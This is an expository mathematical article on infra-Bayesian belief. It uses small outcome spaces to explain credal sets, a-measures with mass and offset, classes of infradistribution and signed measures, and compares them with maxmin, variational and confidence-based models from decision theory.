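# Finite toy models of infra-Bayesian belief and what they leave out

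## Belief on a small outcome space, from one distribution to an infradistribution

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot describe their surroundings exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who first published it in 2020, combined the older field of imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. A Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over what may happen and rates each choice by its expected value, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of generalised distributions and rates each choice by the lowest value that any of them gives it. The full theory concerns infinite histories of actions and observations and needs a good deal of functional analysis, so introductions often use a toy model with only a few outcomes and a set of ordinary probability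 distributions as the belief. These two simplifications leave out different parts of the theory, and a model with two outcomes is enough to begin distinguishing what each one omits.

### Payoffs, credal sets and the worst case

An urn holds 100 balls, each of them red or black, and someone draws one. The outcome space X, the set of things that may happen, is {red, black}. A payoff function f gives each outcome a value, usually between 0 and 1; a bet on black, for example, has f(black) = 1 and f(red) = 0. If the chance of red is p, the expected value of f is

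p · f(red) + (1 − p) · f(black).

Suppose the agent learns only that the urn holds at most 25 red balls. The chance of red is then between 0 and 1/4, and the agent has no basis for thinking one value in that range more likely than another. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent assigns no probabilities to the values in the range, not even ones it has little confidence in.

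The agent can represent its position by keeping every distribution with p between 0 and 1/4. Such a collection is a credal set, a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions over the outcome space. "Closed" means that the set includes its limit points, here the end values 0 and 1/4. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of any two of its distributions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the name to Levi and the general theory of such sets to Walley. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call the same object an imprecise belief. On two outcomes, a credal set is always an interval of probabilities. Kosoy used the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 to explain the idea on the podcast AXRP.

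The lower expectation of f, written h(f), is the smallest expected value of f over everything in the belief set. Expected value changes linearly with p, so on the urn the minimum always falls at one end of the interval:

h(f) = min{ f(black), ¼ f(red) + ¾ f(black) }.

The bet on black has lower expectation 3/4 and the bet on red has 0. A maximin agent takes the option with the greatest lower expectation, so given a choice between the bet on black and a certain payoff of 0.8, it takes the 0.8. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval puts the chance of red at 1/8, values the bet on black at 7/8, and takes the bet. The maximin agent assumes the worst distribution in the set, not the worst outcome, which for the bet on black would be a payoff of 0. If the true distribution lies in the set, the agent's expected payoff cannot fall below h(f).

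Maximin can select an option that a Bayesian would not choose under any single distribution. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%, with six gambles on offer. (Payoffs above 1 do no harm here, since rescaling them rescales every lower expectation under a credal set in the same way.) One gamble pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. Their lower expectations are 1.2, 2.28 and 2.35, and none of the other three gambles reaches 1.3, so maximin selects the certain 2.35. But whatever the chance of heads, at least one of the first two gambles is worth 2.4 or more, with both worth exactly 2.4 at 40%. A different rule, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it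 rejects the certain payment. Troffaes does not say which rule is better overall, but he regards maximin as appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution, and notes that Seidenfeld argued against it for decisions made in sequence.

### Why one distribution was not enough

Kosoy and Appel wanted sets because the guarantees behind Bayesian learning assume realizability, which an agent inside the world cannot count on. Realizability means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Where it holds, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens. But the world contains the agent itself, along with other agents at least as complicated, and an agent that must compute with many hypotheses at once can use only hypotheses simpler than itself. Appel and Kosoy add that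 any family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. The introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the failure with a coin. A Bayesian assumes independent flips with a fixed unknown bias, but the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of every run, the Bayesian gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear once in the next run, and this error persists however many flips it sees.

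A credal set can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which half the bits, say the even ones, are known to be zero. The credal set contains every distribution that makes the even bits zero, whatever it does with the odd bits, which may even be uncomputable. Daniel Filan, the host, asked why a Bayesian could not average over the set. Kosoy answered that an average is again one distribution, with definite predictions about the odd bits that the agent has no reason to trust.

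*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a wager in which this difference costs money. There are two yes–no questions, each with probability 1/2 of the answer being yes, and a powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which one to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, holds a single distribution in which his reply has no influence on the truth, and the bet looks favourable to him. But if the answers are independent, his two planned replies are both right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so his expected result is ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps all the distributions that describe how Omega might choose. Any way of betting has a negative expectation under at least one of them, while refusing gives 0 under all of them, so she refuses.

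An infra-Bayesian agent can hold an ordinary prior over many credal sets and learn which of them fit the world, so it need not plan for the worst case over everything conceivable, which would paralyse it. Kosoy and Pathak study this kind of learning in a repeated game. In each round a learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis attaches to that option, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The learner's regret is its shortfall from the maximin value it could have secured if it had known the true hypothesis but not the adversary's picks. For hypotheses that impose linear constraints on the average outcome, when the set of possible outcomes is a ball, they give a polynomial-time learner whose regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. A learner can also benefit from a friendly environment.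 Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

### Mass, offset and the infradistribution

Credal sets suffice for an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance. But if the agent revises its belief after an observation, applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution can lead it to choose an act that the original plan ruled out. To address this, Kosoy and Appel attached two numbers to each distribution.

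Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the finite version. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is its mass and b ≥ 0 is its offset. It values a payoff function at

λ · μ(f) + b,

where μ(f) is the expected value of f under μ. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the mass keeps track of how probable the agent's present situation was from the start, and the offset keeps track of expected value in situations that did not come about. An ordinary probability distribution is the case λ = 1, b = 0.

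Return to red and black, and take a belief built from two a-measures. The first, A, has a 1/4 chance of red, mass 1 and offset 0. The second, B, puts its whole distribution on red and has mass 1/2 and offset 1/2. They value a payoff function at

A(f) = ¼ f(red) + ¾ f(black) and B(f) = ½ f(red) + ½,

and the lower expectation h(f) is the smaller of the two. For the bet on black, A gives 3/4 and B gives 1/2, so h(f) = 1/2. For the bet on red, A gives 1/4 and B gives 1, so h(f) = 1/4. A payoff of 0 on both outcomes has lower expectation 0, and a payoff of 1 on both has lower expectation 1, as one would want. But halve the stake on black, so that f(black) = 1/2, and A gives 3/8 against B's 1/2. The lower expectation falls from 1/2 to 3/8, whereas under any credal set it would have fallen by half, to 1/4. No credal set reproduces this belief.

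An infradistribution on a finite outcome space is a set H of pairs, each consisting of a measure and a number, that meets these conditions:

- H is nonempty, closed and convex.
- H is upper complete: it already contains every pair that one could add without changing any lower expectation. (Some of these pairs have negative parts, a feature of the original definition.)
- Every minimal point of H is an a-measure. A minimal point is a member that one cannot reach from another member by adding something that can only raise values.
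- H is normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the constant payoff functions. Equivalently, the greatest lower bound of the offsets of the minimal points is 0, and that of their sums λ + b is 1.

The set {A, B} does not satisfy the list because it is not convex. The segment between A and B does, after upper completion. None of the added points changes h, so the two a-measures are enough for calculation.

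An infradistribution can also be described without a set, as a function h that assigns each payoff function a number between 0 and 1, is concave, monotone and continuous, and has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Monotone means that raising a payoff never lowers its value. Concave means that a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values. In the urn with at most 25 red balls, for example, half a bet on red plus half a bet on black always pays 1/2, so it is worth 1/2, while the average of the two lower expectations is only 3/8. Hedging raises the worst-case value here because it removes the uncertainty. If h is also linear, hedging gains nothing, and h is the expected value under a single probability distribution.

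Taking the minimum over the set H, as above, gives the function h. In the other direction, H consists of all pairs (m, b) for which m(f) + b ≥ h(f) at every payoff function f with values between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality, and Kosoy told AXRP that she finds the functional side more elegant. Continuity has to be a separate condition on h, even with only two outcomes. For example, the rule that gives 0 to the constant payoff 0 and 1 to every other payoff function is concave, monotone and normalised, but it jumps at 0, and no set H produces it.

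### Two simplifications and a third sense of "finite"

The usual toy model makes two simplifications. It makes the outcome space finite, and it fixes the mass of every minimal point at 1 and the offset at 0, which turns the infradistribution into a credal set. Kosoy and Appel call such an infradistribution "crisp". A model can make either simplification without the other.

| | Credal set (mass 1, offset 0) | General infradistribution (mass and offset vary) |
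|---|---|---|
| **Finite outcome space** | The urn with at most 25 red balls; the coin in Troffaes | The belief built from A and B |
| **Infinite outcome space** | Bit sequences whose even bits are zero; the game in Kosoy and Pathak | The full theory, on infinite histories |

The rows differ in topology, that is, in which outcomes and distributions count as close to one another. Every payoff function on a finite space is continuous, so continuity is rarely an issue there. On infinite histories many payoff functions are not continuous, and definitions and proofs have to allow for this. The columns differ in the bookkeeping that the update rule depends on. Aryal and colleagues make this second point when distinguishing their work from the literature on credal sets, noting that even in their finite setting an a-measure has an offset as well as a probabilistic part.

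"Finite" can also describe how an agent stores its belief, which is independent of the distinctions in the table. Suppose a coin is flipped forever, and its chance of heads is either 1/4 on every flip or 3/4 on every flip. The outcome space is the infinite set of all sequences of flips, but mixing just two distributions generates the whole credal set. Aryal and colleagues' program stores beliefs in a similar way. Only minimal points affect a lower expectation, and those that are mixtures of other minimal points don't change it, so the program keeps only the extreme ones, much as one can record a polygon by its corners.

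Even on a finite outcome space, a credal set can have too many extreme points to put in a finite list. With three outcomes, the probability distributions form a triangle, and a disc inside it is a credal set with infinitely many extreme points. This can't happen with two outcomes, because the credal set is then an interval, which has at most two ends. The credal set in Kosoy's bit-sequence example also has infinitely many extreme points, one for each way of filling in the odd bits.

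The later sections test the two simplifications separately, by theorem, by hand calculation, against published introductions and in simulation.

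## What mass and offset can express that a credal set cannot

Under the belief built from A and B, a bet on black is worth 1/2 and half of that bet is worth 3/8, which no credal set can produce. Kosoy and Appel proved exactly which ways of valuing payoffs a credal set can produce and which need a mass or an offset. Their theorems also cover infinite outcome spaces, but one or two outcomes are enough to illustrate all their results about mass and offset, and with so few outcomes one can draw a belief as a collection of planes.

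### Beliefs as planes

In the urn, a payoff function is a pair of numbers, x = f(red) and y = f(black), so the payoff functions with values between 0 and 1 fill a square. If value is height above the square, each a-measure is a plane. The two a-measures from the urn have heights

A: x/4 + 3y/4 and B: x/2 + 1/2.

A plane's slopes are the weights that the measure puts on red and black. Its height is the offset b over the corner (0, 0) and λ + b over the corner (1, 1). The lower expectation h is the lower envelope of the planes, the height of the lowest plane at each point. A and B cross along the line y = (2 + x)/3. Halving the stake on black does not halve the value because B is lower at the full bet, (0, 1), while A is lower at half the bet, (0, 1/2).

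Most of the conditions on h follow from this picture. A lower envelope of planes is concave, so h is concave. No plane slopes down as a payoff rises, so h is monotone. If no payoff changes by more than ε, a plane of mass λ changes by at most λε, so the largest mass among the minimal points is the fastest rate at which h can change. Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution bounded when such a largest mass exists, but their original definition does not require one. For example, with a single outcome that pays t, h(t) = √t is an infradistribution even though its tangent lines grow steeper without limit near 0.

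To go from h back to a belief set, keep every plane that nowhere dips below the graph of h. For a plane with slopes m, the smallest offset that achieves this is

b*(m) = max over f of [h(f) − m(f)],

and with that offset the plane just touches the graph. The lower envelope of all these planes cannot fall below h, because none of them does. Nor can it stay above h, because at any point a continuous concave function has planes lying above it that touch it there or come as close as one likes. The trip from h to a set and back therefore returns the same h. Kosoy and Appel proved that the trip in the other direction returns the same set, as long as the set meets the conditions for an infradistribution.

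Two different infradistributions therefore always assign different values to some payoff function. So if an infradistribution has a minimal point whose mass is not 1 or whose offset is not 0, no credal set assigns the same values as it does to all payoff functions.

### Four classes of infradistribution

To sort infradistributions by their masses and offsets, Kosoy and Appel let payoff functions take any bounded values, including negative ones. The square then becomes the whole plane, and a minimal point is an a-measure whose offset cannot be lowered without its plane cutting into the graph of h. The classes they defined include the following, each with an equation for h and an equivalent condition on the minimal points.

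| Class | Equation | Every minimal point has |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f), for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f), for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f), for every constant c | λ = 1 |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f), for every constant c and a ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and b = 0 |

Under a homogeneous belief h, multiplying every payoff by a positive number a multiplies the value by a. This forces the offset of every minimal plane to be 0. To see why, take any plane m(f) + b that lies above h. It also lies above h at af, so a·m(f) + b ≥ a·h(f). Dividing by a gives m(f) + b/a ≥ h(f), and b/a goes to 0 as a grows. The plane m(f) therefore also lies above h, so a plane with a positive offset is not minimal.

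The cohomogeneous equation is the same condition measured from 1 instead of 0. If every payoff's shortfall from 1 is multiplied by a, the value's shortfall is also multiplied by a. The belief built from A and B satisfies the equation because mass and offset add up to 1 in both, with 1 and 0 in A and 1/2 and 1/2 in B. The bet on black falls 1 short if the ball is red, and its value falls 1/2 short. Adding a consolation prize of 1/2 on red halves the shortfall in payoff, so the value rises to 3/4. Because mass and offset add up to 1, the offset can also be read as the probability of something outside the outcome space that pays 1.

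C-additivity means that adding a constant c to every payoff raises the value by exactly c. Kosoy and Appel showed that checking constPayoffs, h(c) = c, is enough, but this shortcut depends on having constants of every size. The belief built from A and B gives a constant payoff c the smaller of c and c/2 + 1/2. When payoffs are limited to between 0 and 1, this is always c, so the belief passes the check even though B has mass 1/2. The check fails for a constant payoff of 2, which has value 3/2. The full equation fails even within the original range, because adding 1/2 to both payoffs of the half bet raises its value from 3/8 to 3/4, while c-additivity requires 7/8.

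C-additivity matters when an agent builds a belief in stages. Suppose a first belief covers a draw x, and a second belief, which may depend on x, covers what happens afterwards. The agent evaluates the payoff under the second belief for each x, then evaluates the results under the first. If the payoff depends only on x, the second belief is applied to a constant and should return it unchanged. This holds when every second-stage belief is C-additive, and the combined belief then agrees with the first about x. Without C-additivity, adding a second stage that doesn't affect the payoff can change the value the agent assigns to it.

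Any two of the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive conditions make a belief crisp, as a plot of its minimal points by mass λ and offset b shows. Normalisation keeps these points in the region where b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1, which has a corner at λ = 1, b = 0. The minimal points of a homogeneous belief lie on the edge b = 0, where λ ≥ 1. Those of a cohomogeneous belief lie on the edge λ + b = 1, where λ ≤ 1, and those of a C-additive belief lie on the vertical line λ = 1. Any two of these lines meet only at the corner, and a belief whose minimal points all lie there is a credal set. Algebra gives the same result when h is both C-additive and homogeneous, since h(c + af) = c + h(af) = c + a·h(f).

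Every credal set satisfies this last equation, so it allows only one response to a change of scale or a guaranteed bonus. Some infradistributions belong to none of the four classes, and updating a credal set on an observation can produce one of these.

### A single outcome

If only one thing can happen, there is only one probability distribution and so only one credal set. It values a payoff of t at t. But any continuous concave function that never decreases and runs from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1 is an infradistribution, for example

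h(t) = min(2t, 1).

The planes are now lines, and the smallest offset can be worked out by hand. For a mass λ between 0 and 2, the difference min(2t, 1) − λt is greatest at t = 1/2, so b* = 1 − λ/2. The minimal points run from mass 2 with offset 0 to mass 0 with offset 1. The belief breaks all four equations. Raising the payoff from 1/2 to 1 both doubles it and adds 1/2 to it, but the value stays at 1. Lowering the payoff from 1/2 to 0 doubles its distance below 1, but the value's distance below 1 goes from 0 to 1.

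An agent can arrive at such a belief by sticking to a plan, even when no uncertainty remains. Suppose that either e or o may happen, that the agent has no idea how probable each is, and that o pays 1/2 whatever the agent does. If its plan earns t when e happens, the worst case over all distributions is min(t, 1/2). Once e happens, only one outcome is left, but an agent that still ranks its options as it did when planning uses min(t, 1/2). Rescaling this so that a payoff of 1 has value 1 gives min(2t, 1). A credal set over the one remaining outcome cannot represent the 1/2 that the agent would have had under o. But an agent that still takes that 1/2 into account is indifferent between a certain 1/2 and a certain 1, so the maximin rule does not make it take the larger amount.

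### How much to bet

Mass can also change what an agent does when both outcomes are still possible. Kosoy gave an example with the outcome space {0, 1} and a belief generated by 3δ₀ and δ₁, where δ₀ is the distribution that makes outcome 0 certain and δ₁ the one that makes outcome 1 certain. The offsets are 0, so the belief is homogeneous, with

h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)).

The agent has half a dollar and can stake any part of it on either outcome at even odds. If it stakes s on outcome 1, it ends with 1/2 + s when it wins and 1/2 − s when it loses, so the bet is worth

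min(3(1/2 − s), 1/2 + s).

This rises with s until s = 1/4, where the two terms are equal and the value is 3/4, and then falls. A stake on outcome 0 only lowers f(1), which lowers the value. So the best choice is to bet a quarter of a dollar on outcome 1.

A credal set never makes an intermediate stake uniquely optimal. Let ℓ be the lowest probability it gives to outcome 1. Staking s on outcome 1 is worth 1/2 + s(2ℓ − 1), which is linear in s. If ℓ is above 1/2, the agent stakes everything on outcome 1. If ℓ is below 1/2, it stakes nothing on outcome 1, and if ℓ is exactly 1/2, all stakes are equally good. The same holds for bets on outcome 0. This is an instance of the crisp equation, with the agent's money as c and the stake as a. Kosoy's claim is about a single bet and an agent whose utility is linear in money. Both conditions matter. For example, a Bayesian whose utility is nonlinear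 in money will often stake only part of it.

The pairs below keep δ₁ fixed and vary the mass and offset attached to δ₀. The top row is an ordinary credal set. The other pairs all lead to a stake of a quarter when the agent starts with half a dollar, but their stakes differ when it starts with slightly less or more.

| Attached to δ₀ | Class | Best stake with $0.40 | With $0.50 | With $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
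| Mass 1, offset 0 | Crisp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mass 3, offset 0 | Homogeneous | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Mass 1, offset 1/2 | C-additive | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mass 1/3, offset 2/3 | Cohomogeneous | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The homogeneous agent stakes half its money. The C-additive agent stakes a quarter-dollar each time, and the cohomogeneous agent stakes half the difference between its money and one dollar. All four beliefs involve the same two distributions, so the differences in behaviour come entirely from mass and offset.

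The toy model's losses here come from keeping only probability distributions, not from being finite. These examples need only one or two outcomes, and a larger outcome space would not help, because credal sets obey the crisp equation on infinite histories just as they do on {0, 1}.

### Parallels in decision theory

Economists studied masses and offsets on probability distributions well before 2020, but they were asking which patterns of choice among uncertain prospects correspond to which decision rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler answered this for credal sets in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Alongside standard requirements, such as transitivity and continuity, they assumed uncertainty aversion, meaning that if an agent is indifferent between two prospects, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. This makes the valuation concave. They also introduced certainty-independence,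 under which mixing two prospects with the same constant prospect, in the same proportion, preserves the preference between them.

Mixing a prospect with a constant rescales and shifts it, so certainty-independence gives both homogeneity and C-additivity. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that any valuation satisfying their conditions is the minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of probability measures, and that this set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all prospects. For each payoff function, their proof finds a probability measure whose expectation equals the valuation there and is never below it elsewhere. This expectation is the touching plane in the duality above. On a finite outcome space, the valuations given by their rule are exactly the crisp infradistributions.

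Kosoy's betting belief violates certainty-independence. A prospect that pays 1/6 on outcome 0 and 1 on outcome 1 is worth min(1/2, 1) = 1/2, so the agent prefers a certain 0.55. Mixing each option half and half with a certain payoff of 1 reverses this preference, because the risky option then pays 7/12 on outcome 0 and 1 on outcome 1 and is worth 1, while the certain option is worth 0.775.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised the agents who rank prospects by

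min over p of [E_p(u(f)) + c(p)],

where u is the agent's utility function and E_p the expected value under the distribution p. The number c(p), which they call an ambiguity index, is an offset attached to p, and the mass is always 1. This is the form of a C-additive belief. A credal set is the special case in which c is 0 inside the set and infinite outside it. As Maccheroni and colleagues point out, the form also covers the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, which macroeconomists and financial economists had been using widely without a foundation of this kind.

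Masses without offsets appear in work by Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*. Their agent gives each distribution a degree of confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1, disregards distributions below some threshold, and ranks prospects by

min over p of [E_p(u(f)) / φ(p)].

Dividing by φ(p) gives p a mass of 1/φ(p). Since utility is 0 for the worst consequence and never negative, a larger mass raises the expected utility under p, so a distribution in which the agent has little confidence is less likely to be the worst case. *On the Confidence Preferences Model* (Chateauneuf and Faro, 2011) sets out the axioms behind the rule. It replaces certainty-independence with the requirement only that indifference be preserved when both acts are mixed with the worst consequence, which scales payoffs towards 0 without shifting them. A further axiom keeps the threshold above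 0, which bounds the masses.

The betting belief has exactly this form. If q is the probability of outcome 0, the confidence function is φ = 1 − 2q/3, which is 1 for δ₁ and 1/3 for δ₀. Chateauneuf and Faro proved the counterintuitive result that greater confidence across the distributions means greater aversion to ambiguity. In the bet, for example, raising the confidence in every distribution to 1 turns the belief into the credal set of all distributions, and the stake drops from a quarter to zero.

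Several confidence functions can describe the same choices, so a distribution can have positive confidence without ever affecting a decision. Chateauneuf and Faro illustrate this with a Bayesian whose distribution is q. The largest confidence function that fits this Bayesian gives any other distribution p a confidence equal to the smallest ratio p(E)/q(E) over all events E. If the Bayesian puts the chance of red at 1/4 and black at 3/4, an even chance of each gets a confidence of 2/3. Dividing the even weights by 2/3 turns them into 3/4 and 3/4, which are at least as large as the Bayesian's 1/4 and 3/4. When payoffs are never negative, these weights never give a lower value than the Bayesian's own. They form one of the points that upper completion adds and that minimal points leave out.

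The variational rule varies only the offset and the confidence rule varies only the mass, but an infradistribution can vary both, as the belief built from A and B does. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, expressed through partial orders over policies. On the mathematical side, she and Appel added the language of a-measures and concave functionals.

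### What a set of a-measures asserts about the world

Economists can treat φ and c as facts about the agent's attitudes, but that reading fits less well if an infradistribution is supposed to be a hypothesis about the world. By the duality, any concave, monotone and normalised valuation counts as a belief, including ones that look more like preferences. For instance, the expected value of √f under a single probability distribution is an infradistribution, though most people would say that the agent believes that one distribution and is risk-averse. A reader pointed out to Kosoy that a credal set can be right or wrong about the true distribution, and asked what feature of reality could determine which set of a-measures is correct.

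Kosoy answered in terms of guarantees. A credal set's guarantee of h(f) lapses altogether if the true distribution is outside the set, whereas a more general infradistribution makes a promise whose size depends on the true distribution. In the betting example, dividing by φ never takes an expected payoff below h(f), so the true expectation is at least φ·h(f). With the quarter-dollar stake, h(f) is 3/4 and the promise is

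(1 − 2q/3) · 3/4.

This is 75 cents if outcome 1 is certain and 25 cents if outcome 0 is certain, which is what the agent would have left in each case.

On this reading, a distribution belongs to the belief to a degree, as in a fuzzy set, and a belief is "crisp" when membership is all or nothing. Chateauneuf and Faro likewise describe their confidence function as a fuzzy set of distributions. Kosoy said that one can define the degree of membership formally for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive infradistributions. She did not extend that claim to other beliefs, such as min(2t, 1) on a single outcome, so for them the reader's question has only the looser answer about guarantees.

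## Why the original definition uses signed measures

Under Kosoy and Appel's original definition, every belief set contains pairs that never determine a payoff's lower expectation, and many of these pairs give an outcome negative weight, which makes no sense as a probability. The set contains these pairs because it must include every pair that can be added without changing any lower expectation. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, some pairs with negative weights meet that condition.

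### Pairs whose value is never negative

A signed measure m gives each outcome a weight that may be positive, zero or negative. Adding up only the negative weights gives m⁻(1), a number that is zero or less. An sa-measure, where the "s" stands for "signed", is a pair (m, b) with

b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0.

The offset b must therefore cover the total negative weight. For example, if m puts 1/2 on one outcome and −1/3 on another, b must be at least 1/3.

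Take the outcome space {0, 1}, write x = f(0) and y = f(1), and let r and s be the weights that m puts on the two outcomes. The pair then values f at rx + sy + b. If x and y can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this is lowest when the payoff is 1 wherever the weight is negative and 0 everywhere else, and the lowest value is b + m⁻(1). So the sa-measures are exactly the pairs for which m(f) + b never goes below 0. In the earlier picture, they are the planes that nowhere dip below ground level over the square of payoff functions. A plane over a square is lowest at a corner, so four inequalities are enough:

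b ≥ 0, b + r ≥ 0, b + s ≥ 0, b + r + s ≥ 0.

An a-measure must satisfy the stricter conditions r ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. The pair (−δ₀, 1), for example, is an sa-measure but not an a-measure. Its value is 1 − f(0), the amount by which the payoff on outcome 0 falls short of the maximum. Every sa-measure on two outcomes is a sum of nonnegative multiples of (δ₀, 0), (δ₁, 0), (−δ₀, 1) and (−δ₁, 1), whose values are f(0), f(1), 1 − f(0) and 1 − f(1). An a-measure adds up payoffs and a constant, while an sa-measure can also add up shortfalls.

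Kosoy and Appel proved a converse. If a continuous linear rule gives every sa-measure a number of at least 0, and does not give 0 to all of them, then up to a positive scale factor it evaluates each pair at some payoff function with values between 0 and 1. The payoff on outcome 0 is the number the rule gives to (δ₀, 0) divided by the number it gives to (0, 1). It is at least 0 because (δ₀, 0) is an sa-measure, and at most 1 because (−δ₀, 1) is one too. If the rule had to be nonnegative only on a-measures, the payoff could exceed 1.

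### Redundant pairs

Suppose an agent is certain of outcome 0, so that its belief is the single pair (δ₀, 0), and someone adds the pair (0, 1), which gives every payoff function the value 1. Since f(0) is at most 1, the new pair never lowers the minimum. The two sets behave identically, so a definition that identifies beliefs by their lower expectations should count them as one belief. The difference between the pairs is

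(0, 1) − (δ₀, 0) = (−δ₀, 1),

which is an sa-measure but not an a-measure. Adding a-measures to (δ₀, 0) can never produce (0, 1), because it can only increase the mass, and (0, 1) has mass 0. Two nonnegative pairs can therefore be comparable at every allowed payoff even though the step from one to the other is signed.

The pair (0, 1) is not redundant next to some a-measures, such as (2δ₀, 0). Subtracting (2δ₀, 0) from (0, 1) gives (−2δ₀, 1), whose offset covers only half the negative weight. Both pairs are therefore needed to form the single-outcome belief from the previous section, in which a payoff of t on outcome 0 has value min(2t, 1).

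Upper completion adds every sa-measure to every member of a belief set. This never changes a lower expectation, because an sa-measure never has a negative value. It is less obvious that the upper completion contains every redundant pair, because a pair can be redundant without lying above any single pair that generates the belief. In the betting belief from the previous section, 3δ₀ and δ₁ generate the value min(3x, y). A pair with weights 3/2 and 1/2 and offset 1/10 is worth 1.6 at the payoff (1, 0), less than the 3 that 3δ₀ gives, and 0.6 at (0, 1), less than the 1 that δ₁ gives. But it is always worth 1/10 more than the even mixture of the two generators, so adding it never lowers the minimum.

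Kosoy and Appel proved that such a mixture always exists. If, for every payoff function, some member of a closed convex belief set gives a value at least as low as the new pair's, then a single member does so for all payoff functions. Their proof takes a pair outside the upper completion and finds a linear rule that gives the pair a lower number than it gives any member of the completion. This rule cannot be negative on any sa-measure, because adding larger and larger multiples of that sa-measure to a member would then lower the member's number without limit. By the converse above, the rule is evaluation at some payoff function. The pair has a lower value at that payoff function than every member of the belief set, so it was not redundant.

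The opposite operation removes anything upper completion could have added. A minimal point is a member of the belief set that does not equal another member plus a nonzero sa-measure. Kosoy and Appel showed that every member is a minimal point plus an sa-measure. Their proof uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, but on a finite outcome space one can find the minimal point directly. The members from which one can reach a given member by adding an sa-measure form a closed and bounded set, so at least one of them gives the lowest value to the constant payoff 1/2. Every nonzero sa-measure has a positive value at that payoff, so that lowest-value member cannot be another member plus a nonzero sa-measure, and it is therefore minimal.

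Kosoy and Appel also proved that two closed convex sets with different minimal points assign different values to some payoff function. Each belief therefore has exactly one upper-complete set and one set of minimal points, and each of these determines the other. For the agent certain of outcome 0, the set with (0, 1) and the set without it have the same upper completion and the same minimal point, (δ₀, 0).

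### Why minimal points have no negative weights

If minimal points did not have to be a-measures, the pair (δ₁ − δ₀, 1) could be a belief on its own. It assigns f = (x, y) the value 1 + y − x, so raising the payoff on outcome 0 lowers the value. It also gives the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the same value, h(0) = h(1) = 1. This belief cannot be normalised, because normalising subtracts h(0) from every value and divides by h(1) − h(0), which is zero here.

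When raising a payoff never lowers its value, negative weights are unnecessary for computing h. Suppose a belief set contains the pair with weights −1/2 and 1 and offset 1/2, whose plane has height

y − x/2 + 1/2.

At x = 1 the height is y, so y ≥ h(1, y). Since h is monotone, h(1, y) ≥ h(x, y), so the plane of height y also lies above h everywhere. This plane belongs to the a-measure (δ₁, 0), and it is lower than the original plane by (1 − x)/2. In general, setting the negative weights to 0 and reducing the offset by their total magnitude gives an a-measure that still lies above h and whose value is never higher than the signed pair's.

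### How the payoff range changes what is redundant

So far no payoff has exceeded 1, and under that limit the pairs (δ₀, 0) and (0, 1) together describe an ordinary probability distribution. If f(0) can be 2, then (0, 1) is no longer redundant, because its value is 1 while the value of (δ₀, 0) is 2. The two pairs together give the value min(f(0), 1). An agent with this belief gains nothing when a guaranteed payoff rises from 1 to 2, so no credal set reproduces its values.

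One can add a pair to any member of a belief set without changing lower expectations if the pair's value is never negative over the allowed payoffs. The table applies this test to two candidate pairs, starting from a belief that consists of (δ₀, 0).

| Allowed payoffs | Pairs that can be added to any member | Is (0, 1) redundant? | Is (2δ₀, 0) redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Sa-measures: the offset covers the total negative weight | Yes | Yes |
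| 0 to 2 | Pairs whose offset covers twice the total negative weight | No | Yes |
| 0 upwards, without limit | A-measures | No | Yes |
| All bounded values, including negative ones | (0, b) with b ≥ 0 | No | No |

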